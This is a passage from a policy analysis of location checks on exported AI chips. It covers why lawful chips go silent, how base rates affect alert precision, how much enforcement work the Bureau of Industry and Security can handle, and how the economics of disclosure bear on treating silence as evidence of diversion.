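Reports on large training runs give higher numbers. Lablup recounts older evidence, from 2024, that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 chips. That is about 17 interruptions a year per 100 chips, nearly 40 times Delta's replacement rate. More recently, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

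A job can be interrupted without its chips going silent. The chips in such a run work in step, so a fault in one can halt all the others. Nearly all of them still have power and a network connection, and would answer a location check while the job restarts.

Even the chip that caused the interruption may be usable immediately. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. It cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes was enough in 73% of cases. These figures are too far apart to give a general rate, but in both cases counting interruptions would overstate the number of chips out of action.

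Salpekar and colleagues classify 678 interruptions by cause, which gives a better idea of how many involve a silent chip. The causes most likely to cut a chip off from the outside are host maintenance, system reboots, faulty network switches or cables, and cooling problems. Together they account for 118 interruptions, or about 17%. The largest category, with 155 cases, was GPU memory faults, many of which would leave the rest of the server able to reply.

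Lablup's records are smaller but easier to interpret. The 504-chip cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. Two made a whole server unreachable, and in two more a GPU dropped off its server's internal connection. Another six needed a GPU reset. The rest were mostly problems such as slow performance, which wouldn't stop a chip from answering. So between four and ten of the 17 failures would probably have stopped at least one chip from answering, and a system that retried for a day or two would not have noticed some of those.

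### Working chips that can't answer

A working chip can still fail to reply, because the reply depends on other equipment and software. The host computer is the most obvious weak point, because its central processor relays the chip's messages. When that processor freezes, every chip in the server goes silent. Cui and colleagues report 27 such lockups among Delta's 106 A100 servers and nine among its 152 H100 servers. Averaged over the study periods, that is roughly one lockup a year for every ten A100 servers and one for every seven H100 servers. In a given year, a Delta chip was more than 20 times as likely to be in a server that froze as to need replacing.

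A chip goes silent immediately when it loses power, and soon after it loses cooling, because operators or automatic controls must shut the hardware down before it overheats. Planned maintenance also silences chips, but the operator knows about it beforehand. Salpekar and colleagues counted 42 interruptions caused by host maintenance and only two caused by cooling.

A change in network settings can stop every chip at a site from reporting its location without affecting the site's work. In the design IAPS outlines, each chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, and the chip's owner has to configure the network to allow it. A technician who later restores the firewall's standard settings would block the connection, perhaps without knowing it existed. IAPS suggests giving each chip several landmark addresses, which helps when one server is down but not when a firewall blocks them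 all.

Some data centers have no connection to the public internet, usually for security, so their chips would never answer an outside landmark server. The June text of the Chip Security Act permits on-site audits, which make more sense for these data centers than a daily check that is certain to fail.

Expired certificates are another likely cause. In the IAPS design, chips and landmark servers prove their identities to each other with signed digital certificates, which normally have an expiry date. If a chip's certificate has expired, the server should reject its reply. If a landmark server's certificate expires, every chip that depends on that server fails its check at the same time, and the fault lies with whoever runs the checks.

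Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, may be the hardest of these causes to deal with. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to add location checks through a firmware update. A chip can't take part in the checks if its owner never installs the update. An owner may also install it, see servers crash, and go back to the previous version, which removes the location function.

Operators have good reasons for such caution. On Delta's A100s, one of the most troublesome components was the GPU system processor, a small helper processor on the chip that can fail because of bugs in its own firmware. Cui and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud business recommends disabling it, giving up some performance for stability. Following that advice would not raise suspicions of smuggling, but an owner who disabled a component needed for location checks for the same reason would look the same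 as one who was hiding something.

Failure studies record crashes and broken parts, so they give no rates for firewall changes, expired certificates or missing firmware. A trial on ordinary customers' chips would have to measure those rates.

### Why silence comes in clusters

Many of these causes affect a whole rack, hall or fleet. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or more than three a year. Network problems caused three, the shared file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that made the power supply fluctuate caused one. None came from a GPU. Operators restarted the system after each outage, so a typical chip on Delta was far more likely to go silent because of something outside the chip than because the chip itself failed.

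Network equipment failures can also make chips look missing, on a smaller scale. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.051% of rack switches crashed or had critical errors each month. That is about 0.6% a year, close to Delta's replacement rate for GPUs, but a failed switch can cut off every server in its rack. Alibaba prevents this by connecting each server to two switches. A location check might also use a separate management network, so the figure is only a rough guide.

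Faulty software can have the widest effect, because operators install the same version on thousands of machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of failures to a firmware bug in solid-state drives. The drives stopped accepting new data, and the operators' software had to remove the affected servers. A similar bug in the firmware that answers location checks could silence chips in many countries on the same day, even if their owners had nothing else in common.

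The number of alerts on a given day depends on whether chips go silent independently or together. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and each is silent on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about ten chips are silent on an average day, and the number rarely exceeds 20. If every failure is a site-wide power cut, all 10,000 chips are silent on one day in 1,000 and none are silent on the rest. The long-run average is the same, but the power cut would overwhelm an office that can handle ten alerts a day and treats each chip as a separate case.

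It would be better to treat chips that go silent together at one site as a single incident. One call to the operator may explain 10,000 alerts, and the explanation would be more credible if the chips came back online. Any chip that stayed silent after the others returned would need its own explanation.

Faults also cluster in particular machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Some of the excluded servers were only slow, and some exclusions were precautions, so the count doesn't show how often servers went silent. Still, it suggests a few bad servers could generate a large share of a site's repeat alerts.

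The table summarizes these events. Durations marked "measured" come from the studies above. The others are judgments about ordinary practice and could be far off for a particular site.

| Event | Signal produced | Usual duration | Chips affected | Record that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Silence | Days to weeks (judgment) | One shipment | Air waybill, carrier tracking |
| Storage before installation | Silence | Weeks to months (judgment) | Up to a whole order | Warehouse receipt, inventory log |
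| Reset or reboot after a fault | Brief silence | 0.88 to 2.2 hours on average, including draining (measured) | One chip or one server | System and job-scheduler logs |
| Return to the maker | Silence from the old chip; contradiction from its replacement | Weeks, or permanent for the old chip (judgment) | One chip or one server | Maker's return record with both serial numbers |
| Spare on a shelf | Silence | Months (judgment) | About 5% of a fleet, if all spares are off (measured at one site) | Inventory log |
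| Planned server maintenance | Silence | Up to 48 hours, including draining (measured) | One server or more | Maintenance ticket |
| Rack-switch failure | Silence | Hours (judgment) | One rack | Network log |
| Power or cooling failure | Silence | Hours to days (judgment) | A hall or site | Utility notice, building-control log |
| Firewall change | Silence | Hours to weeks (judgment) | A site | Network change log |
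| Isolated network | Silence | Permanent (judgment) | A site | Network plan, audit report |
| Expired certificate | Silence | Hours to days (judgment) | One chip up to all users of a landmark | Certificate's expiry date |
| Missing or rolled-back firmware | Silence | Days to months (judgment) | Every chip on that version | Firmware inventory |
| Approved relocation | Silence, then contradiction | Days to weeks, then until a registry update (judgment) | One server up to a site | Authorization, shipping papers, receipt at new site |
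| Resale in place | Usually none | Until a registry update (judgment) | One server up to a site | Sales contract, new end-user statement |
| Scrapping | Silence | Permanent | One server up to a site | Recycler's destruction record |

### Advance notice

Owners can predict most of the long absences in the table. They know in advance when a server will be shipped, and usually when a hall will close for maintenance. IAPS proposes that owners report lawful reasons for their chips going offline, such as resale and decommissioning. These reports could also cover moves, storage and repairs.

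A useful notice would list the serial numbers, the reason, the start date, the destination if there is one, and the date by which the chips should respond again. The system would hold back alerts about those chips until that date. If a chip responded from the stated destination, the system would close the notice for that chip and update the registry. If a chip stayed silent past the date, the system would raise an alert as usual.

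Owners can't report a tornado or a frozen server in advance, but they could report it afterwards, or the system could wait before raising an alert. A two-day deadline would be longer than the longest drain-and-reboot process reported for Delta, though it would also give a smuggler two days before anyone asked questions. The June text of the Chip Security Act leaves room for such a delay before companies report to BIS.

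How much work reporting creates for operators depends mainly on which events need a notice. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s in servers of four. At Delta's overall replacement rate, it would replace about 45 chips a year, and filing a short form for each would be little trouble. But each of Delta's H100 servers had a critical error about every 292 hours, or 30 times a year. If every error led to a reboot, the site would have 75,000 reboots a year. That is an upper limit, since most of the recorded errors were memory-access errors, which faulty user code can cause. Even a tenth as many would be too many to report by hand.

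Large operators could automate the reports. Much of the information already exists in software like the *Beam* team's, which detects faults, removes servers from use and certifies them before they return. Connecting such software to a government or chipmaker's system would take engineering work, and a small owner may have only a spreadsheet. Avellar and Grunewald note that current US record-keeping rules don't generally require inventory logs. Data centers with pre-approved status as Data Center Validated End Users must keep them and report twice a year, but regular notices would be a new duty for everyone else. The notices would also reveal when a site was short of capacity or had equipment in transit, which owners would reasonably want to keep from competitors and thieves.

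A notice still needs checking because a smuggler can file one too, claiming that servers already in Shenzhen have been moved to storage for six months. Even hardware that inspectors can see may be fake. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors after the real ones had gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

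The best check is confirmation from someone who wouldn't gain from a false claim. If an owner says a chip has gone back to its maker, the maker can say whether it arrived, and can switch it on and verify its cryptographic identity. A carrier can confirm a shipment, and a power company can confirm a blackout. Claims that chips are in storage are harder to check, because the warehouse may belong to the owner or a friend. An inspector could choose a few serial numbers at random and have staff power up those chips on a live video call. Because a sticker can't prove a chip's identity, the inspector would verify each one using its cryptographic key.

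A scrapped chip can't be switched on for a check, and a recycler's certificate may be false, covering broken boards while the working ones go elsewhere. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Maarten Bron of Keysight, a test-equipment company, says that someone who extracted the secret identifiers from a discarded chip could in theory give another chip a false identity. The registry should therefore cancel a chip's identity as soon as the owner reports it destroyed, and treat any later reply under that identity as an alert. Inspectors could also witness the destruction of large batches, which would be cheaper than looking for the chips afterwards.

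## Base rates and the number of alerts

Lawful chips vastly outnumber diverted ones, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct alerts. The ratio between the two depends on the base rate, which is the share of diverted chips in a group before anyone considers an alert. Researchers know the base rate for exported AI chips only very roughly.

### Bayes' rule for an alert

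Suppose smugglers have diverted 100 of 10,000 chips, and a check raises an alert for 80% of the diverted chips and 1% of the lawful ones. That gives 80 correct alerts and 99 false alarms. The precision (the share of alerts that concern diverted chips) is 80 out of 179, or about 45%, even though the check raises no alert for 99% of lawful chips.

Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in symbols:

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

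Here b is the base rate, h is the chance that a diverted chip raises an alert, and f is the chance that a lawful chip raises one.

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a chip is diverted by the likelihood ratio, h/f, which is how many times more probable an alert is from a diverted chip than from a lawful one. In the example this ratio is 80, so an alert raises the odds from 1:99 to 80:99.

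When chips are checked repeatedly, the base rate changes over time. Some chips in the registry may already be in the wrong place when checks begin. They cause a burst of alerts in the first weeks, and investigators open cases on them. After that, new correct alerts come only from newly diverted chips, while false alarms continue at the same rate. An agency therefore needs to know both the share of chips already diverted when checks begin, which is the base rate for the first weeks, and the share newly diverted each week, which is the base rate after that.

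### How many chips reach China

Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Their report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, uses a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s, though Grunewald and Fist warn that the data are patchy and probably unreliable.

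Tavenner does not say who estimated that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The likely source is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz, which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Its medians are 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power in which a newer B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate of actual chips was 378,000.

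Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Juniewicz estimated the total from both ends. On the supply side, indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted. Two cases account for more than 80% of them, with about 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case and 50,000 linked to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the 50,000 is the difference. Juniewicz's model allows for the possibility that none of these missing chips went to China.

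The model then scales up the allegations to include undetected smuggling, and this step adds most of the uncertainty. Juniewicz assumes that reporters and investigators have found between 10% and 80% of all diverted chips, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. On the buyers' side, the model multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (roughly 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves.

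The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which are close given how uncertain the inputs are. The agreement between the published estimates is less reassuring because they aren't independent. Juniewicz took the buyer-side method from Grunewald and Fist's CNAS model, and ChinaTalk started from that model's 2024 total, so an error in the model would have carried over to both estimates.

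Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the market-research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that public statistics show at least $11 billion of suspicious trade for 2026. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, so they infer that the servers contain AI chips from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 each. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if every server held eight. This conversion is crude, but it gives no sign that smuggling has largely stopped since 2025.

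The cases researchers can document individually are tiny in comparison. Kondi found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. At the same price of about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would come to roughly 440 chips.

### The size of the exported fleet

There is no good public count of controlled chips outside the United States, so the best starting point is the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a later Epoch figure of 20 million. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. That leaves about 10% for everyone else, or 2 million of the 20 million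 H100-equivalents.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The shares date from early 2025 and cover only large systems, and the world total includes chips that Google, Amazon and Huawei design for themselves. The number of physical chips also depends on the mix of old and new models. The fleet of 3 million used below is a round number of about the right size, but the fleet could be 1 million or 10 million by the time mandatory checks begin. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers about a thirtieth of the 3 million figure.

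The registry could also start almost empty. If the rules cover only chips exported after they take effect, the hundreds of thousands that smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025 will never appear in it, and the burst of alerts they would have caused will not occur.

### A worked illustration

No mandatory system has published alert data, so every number in this example is an assumption. Suppose a system checks 3 million lawful chips every week, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. That produces 3,000 false alarms a week, or 156,000 a year. Suppose also that smugglers divert another 60,000 registered chips over the year, and that 80% of these raise an alert, which investigators count once per chip. Then 48,000 of the year's 204,000 alerts are correct, a precision of about 24%. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to 15,600 and raise precision to about 75%.

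Precision is low because newly diverted chips are so rare. About 1,154 chips are newly diverted each week, against 3 million lawful ones, so the odds that a given chip is newly diverted are about 1 to 2,600 before an alert. An alert multiplies those odds by 800 (the 80% detection rate divided by the 0.1% false-alarm rate). That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds only to 800 to 2,600, which again gives a precision of 24%.

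If all 60,000 diversions had happened before the checks began, the first week would bring 48,000 correct alerts and 3,000 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. An agency that judged the system by that week would expect much higher precision than it would get later.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve. At Delta, the Illinois supercomputer, servers were unavailable 0.6% to 0.7% of the time, so a single check at a random moment might find as many as seven chips in 1,000 silent. Most of these would answer within two days, and a system that waited that long could plausibly reach 0.1%. Reaching 0.01% would also require owners to report repairs, because at Delta's replacement rate, 3 million chips would need about 13,500 replacements a year, nearly as many as the 15,600 false alarms that a 0.01% rate allows from all causes.

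The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | False alarms a year | Correct alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 156,000 | 48,000 | 24% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 1,560,000 | 48,000 | 3% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 15,600 | 48,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 chips diverted | 156,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| 280,000 chips diverted | 156,000 | 224,000 | 59% |
| 40% of diverted chips raise an alert | 156,000 | 24,000 | 13% |
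| All diverted chips raise an alert | 156,000 | 60,000 | 28% |
| 1 million lawful chips | 52,000 | 48,000 | 48% |
| 10 million lawful chips | 520,000 | 48,000 | 8% |
| Monthly checks | 36,000 | 48,000 | 57% |
| Daily checks | 1,095,000 | 48,000 | 4% |

Precision depends only on the ratio of correct alerts to false alarms, so doubling the false-alarm rate lowers precision exactly as much as halving the number of diverted chips. The false-alarm rate matters most because it is the least certain. The tests on honest machines in the United States gave rejection rates of 5% to 20%, at least 50 times the 0.1% in the example, while a system with retries and good records might have a rate far below 0.1%. The number of diverted chips comes next. The 280,000 in the table is Epoch's median for 2025, and 10,000 is the bottom of the CNAS range for 2024.

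Catching every diverted chip would raise precision by only four points, but better detection also reduces the number of missed diversions. The system misses 12,000 diversions in the example and would miss 36,000 if only 40% of diverted chips raised an alert.

### Counting chips or incidents

The number of chips behind the 156,000 false alarms depends on how often the same chips fail. If false alarms occur at random, they will affect about 152,000 different chips over the year. But chips on bad network routes tend to fail repeatedly. If the same 3,000 chips fail every week and investigators count each chip once, the flagged chips will include 3,000 innocent ones and 48,000 diverted ones, so 94% will be diverted. The weekly false-alarm rate is 0.1% in both cases, so a published rate is hard to interpret without the number of distinct chips that raised false alarms.

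False alarms also come in groups, since a power cut or a firewall change can silence a whole site. If every false alarm belongs to a group of 500 with one cause, the 156,000 false alarms become 312 incidents, or about six a week, which a small office could handle.

This is a best case, though. If 99% of the false alarms come in groups of 500 and the other 1% occur individually, there will be 309 group incidents and 1,560 individual ones, for a total about six times the best case. Isolated faults would then create most of the work, which is a good reason to have owners report individual repairs automatically.

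Smugglers also move chips in batches. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another broker arranged an order of 2,400. If the 48,000 correct alerts come in batches of 200, they make up 240 incidents. With 312 false incidents, precision is 43% per incident, compared with 24% per chip. In batches of 2,000, the correct alerts make up only 24 incidents, and precision per incident falls to 7%, even though each correct incident leads to ten times as many chips. An agency that chose cases only by their chance of being right would undervalue large shipments.

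CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner that the broad goal of enforcement is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. Counting incidents suits that goal because an investigator needs only one good lead into each ring.

### Cloud giants and unknown resellers

A single base rate for the whole fleet hides large differences between owners. Epoch AI (2026) lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle as the largest owners of Nvidia computing power. These companies buy chips for their own data centers and would lose far more from a smuggling conviction than they could make by reselling servers. According to Juniewicz, all known diversion cases involve middlemen. Most of the resale trade passes through small firms. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, with a diffuse worldwide network of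 smaller resellers beneath them.

Suppose that large cloud companies hold 2 million of the 3 million lawful chips in the example, and that only 600 of the 60,000 diverted chips come from them. All other owners together hold the remaining 1 million lawful chips and account for the other 59,400 diverted chips. Both groups have a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

| Owner | False alarms a year | Correct alerts a year | Precision |
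|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | 104,000 | 480 | 0.5% |
| All other owners | 52,000 | 47,520 | 48% |

The same alert is about 100 times more likely to be correct when it comes from the second group. The split is invented, but with any realistic split, alerts from the second group would still be more likely to be correct, which gives an agency an obvious basis for ranking them. But if BIS routinely ignored alerts from famous companies, smugglers would notice and could pay a corrupt employee at one of them to help them avoid scrutiny. The involvement of a well-known company elsewhere in the supply chain doesn't rule out smuggling either. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* notes that one of the three defendants in the Super Micro case co-founded the company and sat on its board.

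### Chips that never enter the data

Both tables assume that the diverted chips are in the registry, but many may not be. US prosecutors say that the Southeast Asian firm at the center of the Super Micro case lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying, and that most of them went on to China through brokers. Chips that take this route may never connect to a landmark server from their declared address, so a system that registers a chip at its first reply would have no record of them.

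If half of the 60,000 diverted chips in the example never enter the registry, correct alerts fall to 24,000 and precision to 13%. The system misses 36,000 diverted chips instead of 12,000. The agency would see only a drop in correct alerts, as it would if smuggling had declined.

If the registry lists each chip from the day it ships, with a deadline for its first reply, a chip that goes straight to Shenzhen becomes a silent chip and raises an alert. Such a registry requires sales records from companies along the supply chain, which the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department demand. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects those companies to have the information readily available. That is plausible for a chip designer or a large distributor, but much less so for a reseller that plans to disappear.

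### What BIS can handle

In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment. A bill text on congress.wiki puts the previous year's total at just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries. These checks cover every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to machine tools. Even if BIS checked only AI chips, it would take 111 years at the 2025 pace to check each of the 204,000 alerts in the example separately. If the alerts were grouped into incidents, with 500 false alarms or 200 diverted chips in each, BIS would need to make 552 visits, or 30% of the 2025 total.

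BIS's export control officers, who are stationed at embassies and consulates, carry out about 88% of the checks. BIS had only 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and Grunewald and Fist counted six for East, South and Southeast Asia combined. There were 25 by the time of the fiscal 2027 budget request, and Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS wants more than 65. Each officer completed about 135 checks in 2025 if 12 did the work, or about 65 if 25 did. At those rates, 65 officers could complete roughly 4,200 to 8,800 checks a year, which would be more than enough for the grouped incidents but would cover only a few percent of the individual alerts.

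BIS's budget is growing too. It rose from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to $235 million in fiscal 2026, and the agency has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases. The Mondaq article gives 1,077 as the number of new positions, while Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives it as the size of the whole staff. The second is more likely, since the new posts listed in the Mondaq article add up to 425.

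Besides making visits, BIS investigates violations. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, and it also completed 53 administrative cases and sent 455 warning letters. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that investigators already have more cases and leads than they can handle, according to Torres Trade Law. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed export controls on Russia and Belarus and found that BIS did not always open an investigative lead after a check with an unfavorable result. More alerts would make that problem worse unless the new staff included enough people to follow up.

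### The CSET simulation

The best-known argument that location checks are worth their cost is CSET's October 2026 simulation of more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers modeled the cost of ping-based checks and inspections and the expected number of diverted chips each would detect. Ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

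The direction of the result is easy to believe, because an inspector has to fly to a site and can examine only a sample of its chips, while a landmark server can time every connected chip for almost nothing. The result also held in every scenario, so it doesn't depend on a single choice of inputs. But diverted chips per dollar accounts for false alarms only if the cost includes the work of dismissing them, and Feldgoise does not mention false alarms when he describes the model to Tavenner.

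Investigating the alerts could cost far more than running the checks. If the checks in the example cost $5 million a year, which is within the published estimates for landmark servers, 48,000 correct alerts work out to about $104 per diverted chip. If each of the 204,000 alerts also needs $1,000 of staff time, the total rises to $209 million, or about $4,350 per diverted chip. That is more than the $122 million that BIS had for enforcement before its latest budget request. If investigators instead handle the alerts as 552 incidents at $20,000 each, the total is about $16 million, or $335 per diverted chip. The costs per alert and per incident are guesses, but on these numbers grouping alerts saves far more money than any plausible reduction in the cost of the servers.

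## How strongly silence points to diversion

A silent chip gives BIS nothing to measure, but there is a simple argument that it has probably been diverted. A lawful owner can easily keep a chip reporting, while a diverter has good reason to stop it, so silence should be rare among lawful chips and common among diverted ones.

Brass and Aarne come close to this view. Their examples of chips "behaving suspiciously" include chips that never report, chips that have stopped reporting, and chips that report a location in the middle of the ocean. They allow for innocent causes when a chip's reply time changes, but mention none for silence.

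### Can lawful owners keep chips reporting?

Chips at a well-run site can usually reply to a location check. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, AI chips already transmit a lot of data on their temperature and power use, so a location reply would add little. Nvidia plans to make its tracking software compulsory for its overseas cloud customers, so it evidently expects them to cope.

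But a lawful chip also goes silent when its host computer freezes, a firewall blocks its messages or a certificate expires. The IAPS outline calls for clear notice to owners that their chips must contact landmark servers regularly, but a company that bought its servers secondhand might never receive that notice and so might not know to keep its chips reporting. Most lawful chips still report on most days, and how strongly silence points to diversion depends on how often they don't.

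### Do diverters want silence?

If a chip is in Shenzhen, it will reply too slowly to be cleared or its replies will contradict the registry, so the smuggler's obvious course is to disconnect it. The smuggler can't easily leave another device behind to answer in its place. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the secret key needed to answer on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove.

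Smugglers can also let the chip answer but delay its replies. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment in which added delay shifted a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This works best over short distances. If a chip registered in Canada were really in South Africa, its replies would need so much delay that it could be almost anywhere, which would look suspicious. Another option is a private fiber line. Brass and Aarne estimate that one from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, and say many potential adversaries probably have access to such fiber already.

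Whether a diverter keeps the chips replying or lets them go silent depends on how much it fears discovery. Brass and Aarne distinguish attackers who will spend heavily to stay hidden, such as shell companies, from those who don't mind being discovered, such as rogue states. The first kind has reason to pay for convincing replies. A rogue state can just unplug the chips, and so can a reseller that will have dissolved before anyone follows up.

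Diverters have no reason to silence a chip when diversion changes its user but not its location. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, gives the example of a server in Singapore that could be part of Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud or be controlled by a Chinese shell company. The shell company would want its chips to report on time, because each confirmed location would make it look lawful.

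### The likelihood ratio of silence

Both premises are therefore true only some of the time, and the likelihood ratio combines them in one number:

L(t) = D(t) / W(t)

D(t) is the share of diverted chips that give no valid reply for t days after BIS starts counting, and W(t) is the share of lawful chips that do the same. Nobody has published either figure for AI chips, so the numbers below are invented.

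| Length of silence | Lawful chips silent | Diverted chips silent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of diversion, 1% base rate | Chance of diversion, 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 90% | 45 | 31% | 4% |
| 30 days | 0.3% | 85% | 283 | 74% | 22% |

With 10,000 chips and a 1% base rate, 100 chips are diverted and 9,900 are lawful. After one day, 90 diverted chips and 198 lawful ones are silent, so a silent chip is more likely to be lawful than diverted. After 30 days, 85 diverted chips and about 30 lawful ones are still silent.

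The argument from silence therefore also depends on diversion not being too rare. With a base rate of 0.1%, even a chip that has been silent for a month is probably lawful. This lower rate may be more realistic for a chip that was answering properly until recently, since anyone who moved it must have done so after its last good reply. In the earlier illustration, smugglers diverted 60,000 chips a year from a fleet of about 3 million, or roughly 0.17% a month.

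The ratio grows with time because lawful chips start replying again. In the example, 85% of the lawful chips that were silent on the first day reply within the month, compared with about 6% of the diverted ones.

This growth eventually stops. If 0.2% of lawful chips never answer again because their owners have scrapped them or moved them to isolated networks without telling anyone, the ratio can't rise above about 425. With a 1% base rate, the chance of diversion then can't rise above 81%, however long BIS waits. Waiting beyond the first month would add little. Getting owners to report scrapped chips would help more, because BIS could then leave those chips out of the count.

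The chance that a silent chip was diverted depends more on the share of lawful chips that go silent than on the share of diverted chips that do. At a 1% base rate of diversion, if 85% of diverted chips and 0.3% of lawful chips stay silent for 30 days, a chip silent that long has a 74% chance of having been diverted. Lowering the diverted share to 60% reduces that chance only to 67%, but raising the lawful share to 1% instead reduces it to 46%. The lawful share is also easier to measure, since a trial can follow chips whose location inspectors have confirmed. Nobody can draw a fair sample of diverted chips, because the known ones are those whose smugglers got caught.

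Silence is also weaker evidence of diversion if some diverted chips stay in place. Suppose a third of diverted chips never move but serve a prohibited user, and go silent no more often than lawful chips. The share of diverted chips that are silent for a day then falls from 90% to about 61%, or from 45 times the share of lawful chips to 30 times. If 1% of all chips are diverted, the chance that a chip silent for a day is diverted falls from 31% to 23%.

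### Silence as bad news

Economists have studied what a buyer should conclude when a seller who could prove something chooses not to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may stay quiet about the count but may not lie.

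If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have got a better price by promising "at least three". Likewise, buyers take a promise of "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Buyers assume the worst that the seller's words allow, so the seller does best by revealing the exact number. Economists call this "unraveling".

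In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", which is justified if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect whenever the salesman withholds something.

A chip's signed and timed reply comes close to the proof in these models. The reply is easy to send, and a chip in Shanghai can't reply as quickly as one in Tokyo without a private line. If every lawful chip could always reply, silence would prove diversion even if smugglers had taken only one chip in a million.

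Milgrom saw that his result held only if the buyer could verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested modeling a salesman who holds an unknown amount of evidence, but did not pursue the problem. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the related question of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) present it in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, a sender has evidence with probability p. Otherwise the sender has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none.

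*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes what happens when investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding bad news. Managers with bad news can pass for uninformed ones, so unraveling stops partway. Investors still mark the company down, but less than they would if they knew the manager had something to disclose.

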